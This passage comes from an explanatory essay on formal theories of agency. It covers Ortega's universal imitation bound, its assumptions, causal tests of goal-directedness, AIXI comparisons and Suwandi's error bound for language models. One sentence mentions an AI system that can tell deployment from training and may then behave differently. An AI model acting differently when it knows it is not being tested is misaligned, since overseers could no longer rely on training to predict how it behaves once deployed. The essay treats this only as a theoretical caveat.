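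Suppose two equally weighted programs predict the same responses from the world, but one presses left 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the agent presses left and treats its own action as evidence, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first program. The agent is then more likely to press left again, and a second press makes the odds 81 to 1. It becomes almost certain of the first program without having learnt anything about the world. Under Ortega's rule, a program gains weight only by predicting the world's responses, so the odds stay even.

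To act, the agent samples a program according to the current weights and does what that program would do next. This resembles Thompson sampling, but the agent doesn't compute a best policy, because each program already specifies how to act.

If the agent can't learn from its own actions, it has to learn how to act from another source. In earlier work with the same update rule, Ortega and Daniel Braun usually paired each model of the environment with the best policy for a stated objective. Ortega now uses examples from the environment instead. Suppose the history contains a series of questions, and a coin toss after each one determines whether the environment or the agent supplies the answer. The environment's answers give the agent evidence about how such answers continue, and when the agent has to answer, its target is the answer the environment would have supplied.

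Ortega proves that the agent's answers approach this target. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the target's, when the agent writes its $t$-th answer. Then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le r \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the starting weight of the program that describes the world and $r$ is the highest odds that the agent, rather than the world, has to write an answer. If $w = 2^{-100}$ and the coin is fair, $r$ is 1 and the total is at most about 69. If each question has exactly one correct answer, the agent makes at most 69 mistakes on average, however many questions it gets. If it has to write 90% of the answers, $r$ is 9 and the bound rises to about 624.

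The proof first bounds the agent's total error in predicting the answers that come from the world, as in Solomonoff's theory. A coin toss determines whether each answer comes from the world or the agent, so the questions left to the agent are on average no different from the ones it has seen answered, and the bound carries over to them.

The target can be any computable rule for answering, including a random one. For example, if each question describes a finite decision problem with its rewards, and the world's answers are the policies that maximise reward, the agent learns to produce those policies. It could also learn to obey a safety constraint or follow a written set of rules. Ortega treats reward as one kind of observation among many, which an agent may ignore. In AIXI, by contrast, the agent's purpose is to maximise a reward supplied from outside.

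### What universal imitation assumes

The coin toss is the most demanding assumption. Its odds may depend on the history, but its result must not depend on what the world would have written. Ortega says this can fail if the world answers only the easy questions, or if the agent can tell beforehand whether it will have to answer. In either case, the agent may answer badly even if it predicts the world's answers well. An AI system that can tell deployment from training would be an example of the second case.

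The theorem also assumes that a computable program describes the world and that the agent can sample from an incomputable mixture. No computable agent can match this agent in general, because every computable rule fails on some computable interaction. Ortega says that his results guarantee neither optimal reward nor safety.

The agent can also only be as good as its target. If the world's answers come from a go player who wins 60% of games, then under the bound the agent's moves approach that player's, even if better ones exist. If the world provides no demonstrations, as in the earlier example with 1,024 buttons, the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will find the right button.

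Imitation also doesn't ensure that an agent passes the causal test, even though Ortega's theory explains how the agent could acquire purposeful behaviour from examples. If the world's answers come from a thermostat that ignores changes to the heater, a successful imitator ignores them too and fails the test, whereas an agent that learns from an engineer who reverses the switch after the heater is rewired learns to do the same and can pass.

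Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI's universal mixture over whole histories can fail to learn an environment that copies each action. Ortega's agent seems to avoid this problem because it updates only on the world's responses, like the hybrid they mention, and its class of hypotheses includes programs that copy the action. In that environment, such a program never predicts a response wrongly, so its weight never falls below its starting value.

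The objection matters more for language models trained on ordinary transcripts. Suwandi points out that modelling actions and responses together doesn't by itself establish that a model approximates a causal mixture. Even a good approximation can be poor in a particular environment. Suppose that a model's average prediction loss in training exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits per episode, and that the new policy reaches some situations up to $\kappa$ times as often as the training policy did. Suwandi proves that in infinitely many environments $\mu$ the additional prediction error can be of the order of

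$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $\kappa = 5$ and a complexity of 10 bits, this is about 51. The problem is worse for an agent that plans, because it tends to favour actions whose value its model overestimates.

### Choosing a definition

The choice of definition depends on the question and on the information available.

| Question | Approach | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How well would the system do at unfamiliar tasks? | Legg-Hutter score, or an estimate such as AIQ | An interface, a reference machine and rewards |
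| Did something aim at this outcome? | Causal test that includes the creation process | Variables, and experiments that change their mechanisms |
| Will the installed system adapt if its actions have new effects? | Causal test of the system alone | The same, and a decision about what counts as its policy |
| Does attributing a certain goal help predict it? | Goal-directedness measure | A candidate goal, a causal model and observed behaviour |
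| What would it gain by influencing? | Incentive analysis | A causal diagram that is also right about the mechanisms |
| What must it know about the world? | World-model theorems | Evidence of competence at many goals or after many changes |
| Can its internal states count as beliefs? | Structural interpretation | Its internal workings and a proposed model of its inputs |

Clarifying which question someone is asking resolves most disagreements, but not all. For example, causal and evidential agents make opposite choices in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Even if each applies its own formula correctly, at most one is right about what a rational agent should do.

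Biehl and Virgo's definition conflicts with the causal test if both are meant to define agency. Their lamp counts as an agent even when its buttons are disconnected, but under the causal test a part whose output has no effects can't be an agent. A researcher can use both to study different questions, such as what the lamp's states could represent and whether it responds to what its buttons do, but must choose one to decide which systems are agents.

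AIXI and universal imitation give a designer different targets. Given both a reward for winning at go and demonstrations by the player who wins 60% of games, AIXI aims for the highest expected reward, while Ortega's imitation agent aims to play as the demonstrator would. They therefore choose different moves when the demonstrator's move isn't the one with the highest expected reward. Either theory can still describe the other's behaviour after the fact, since any policy maximises some reward function and an imitator can copy a reward maximiser.
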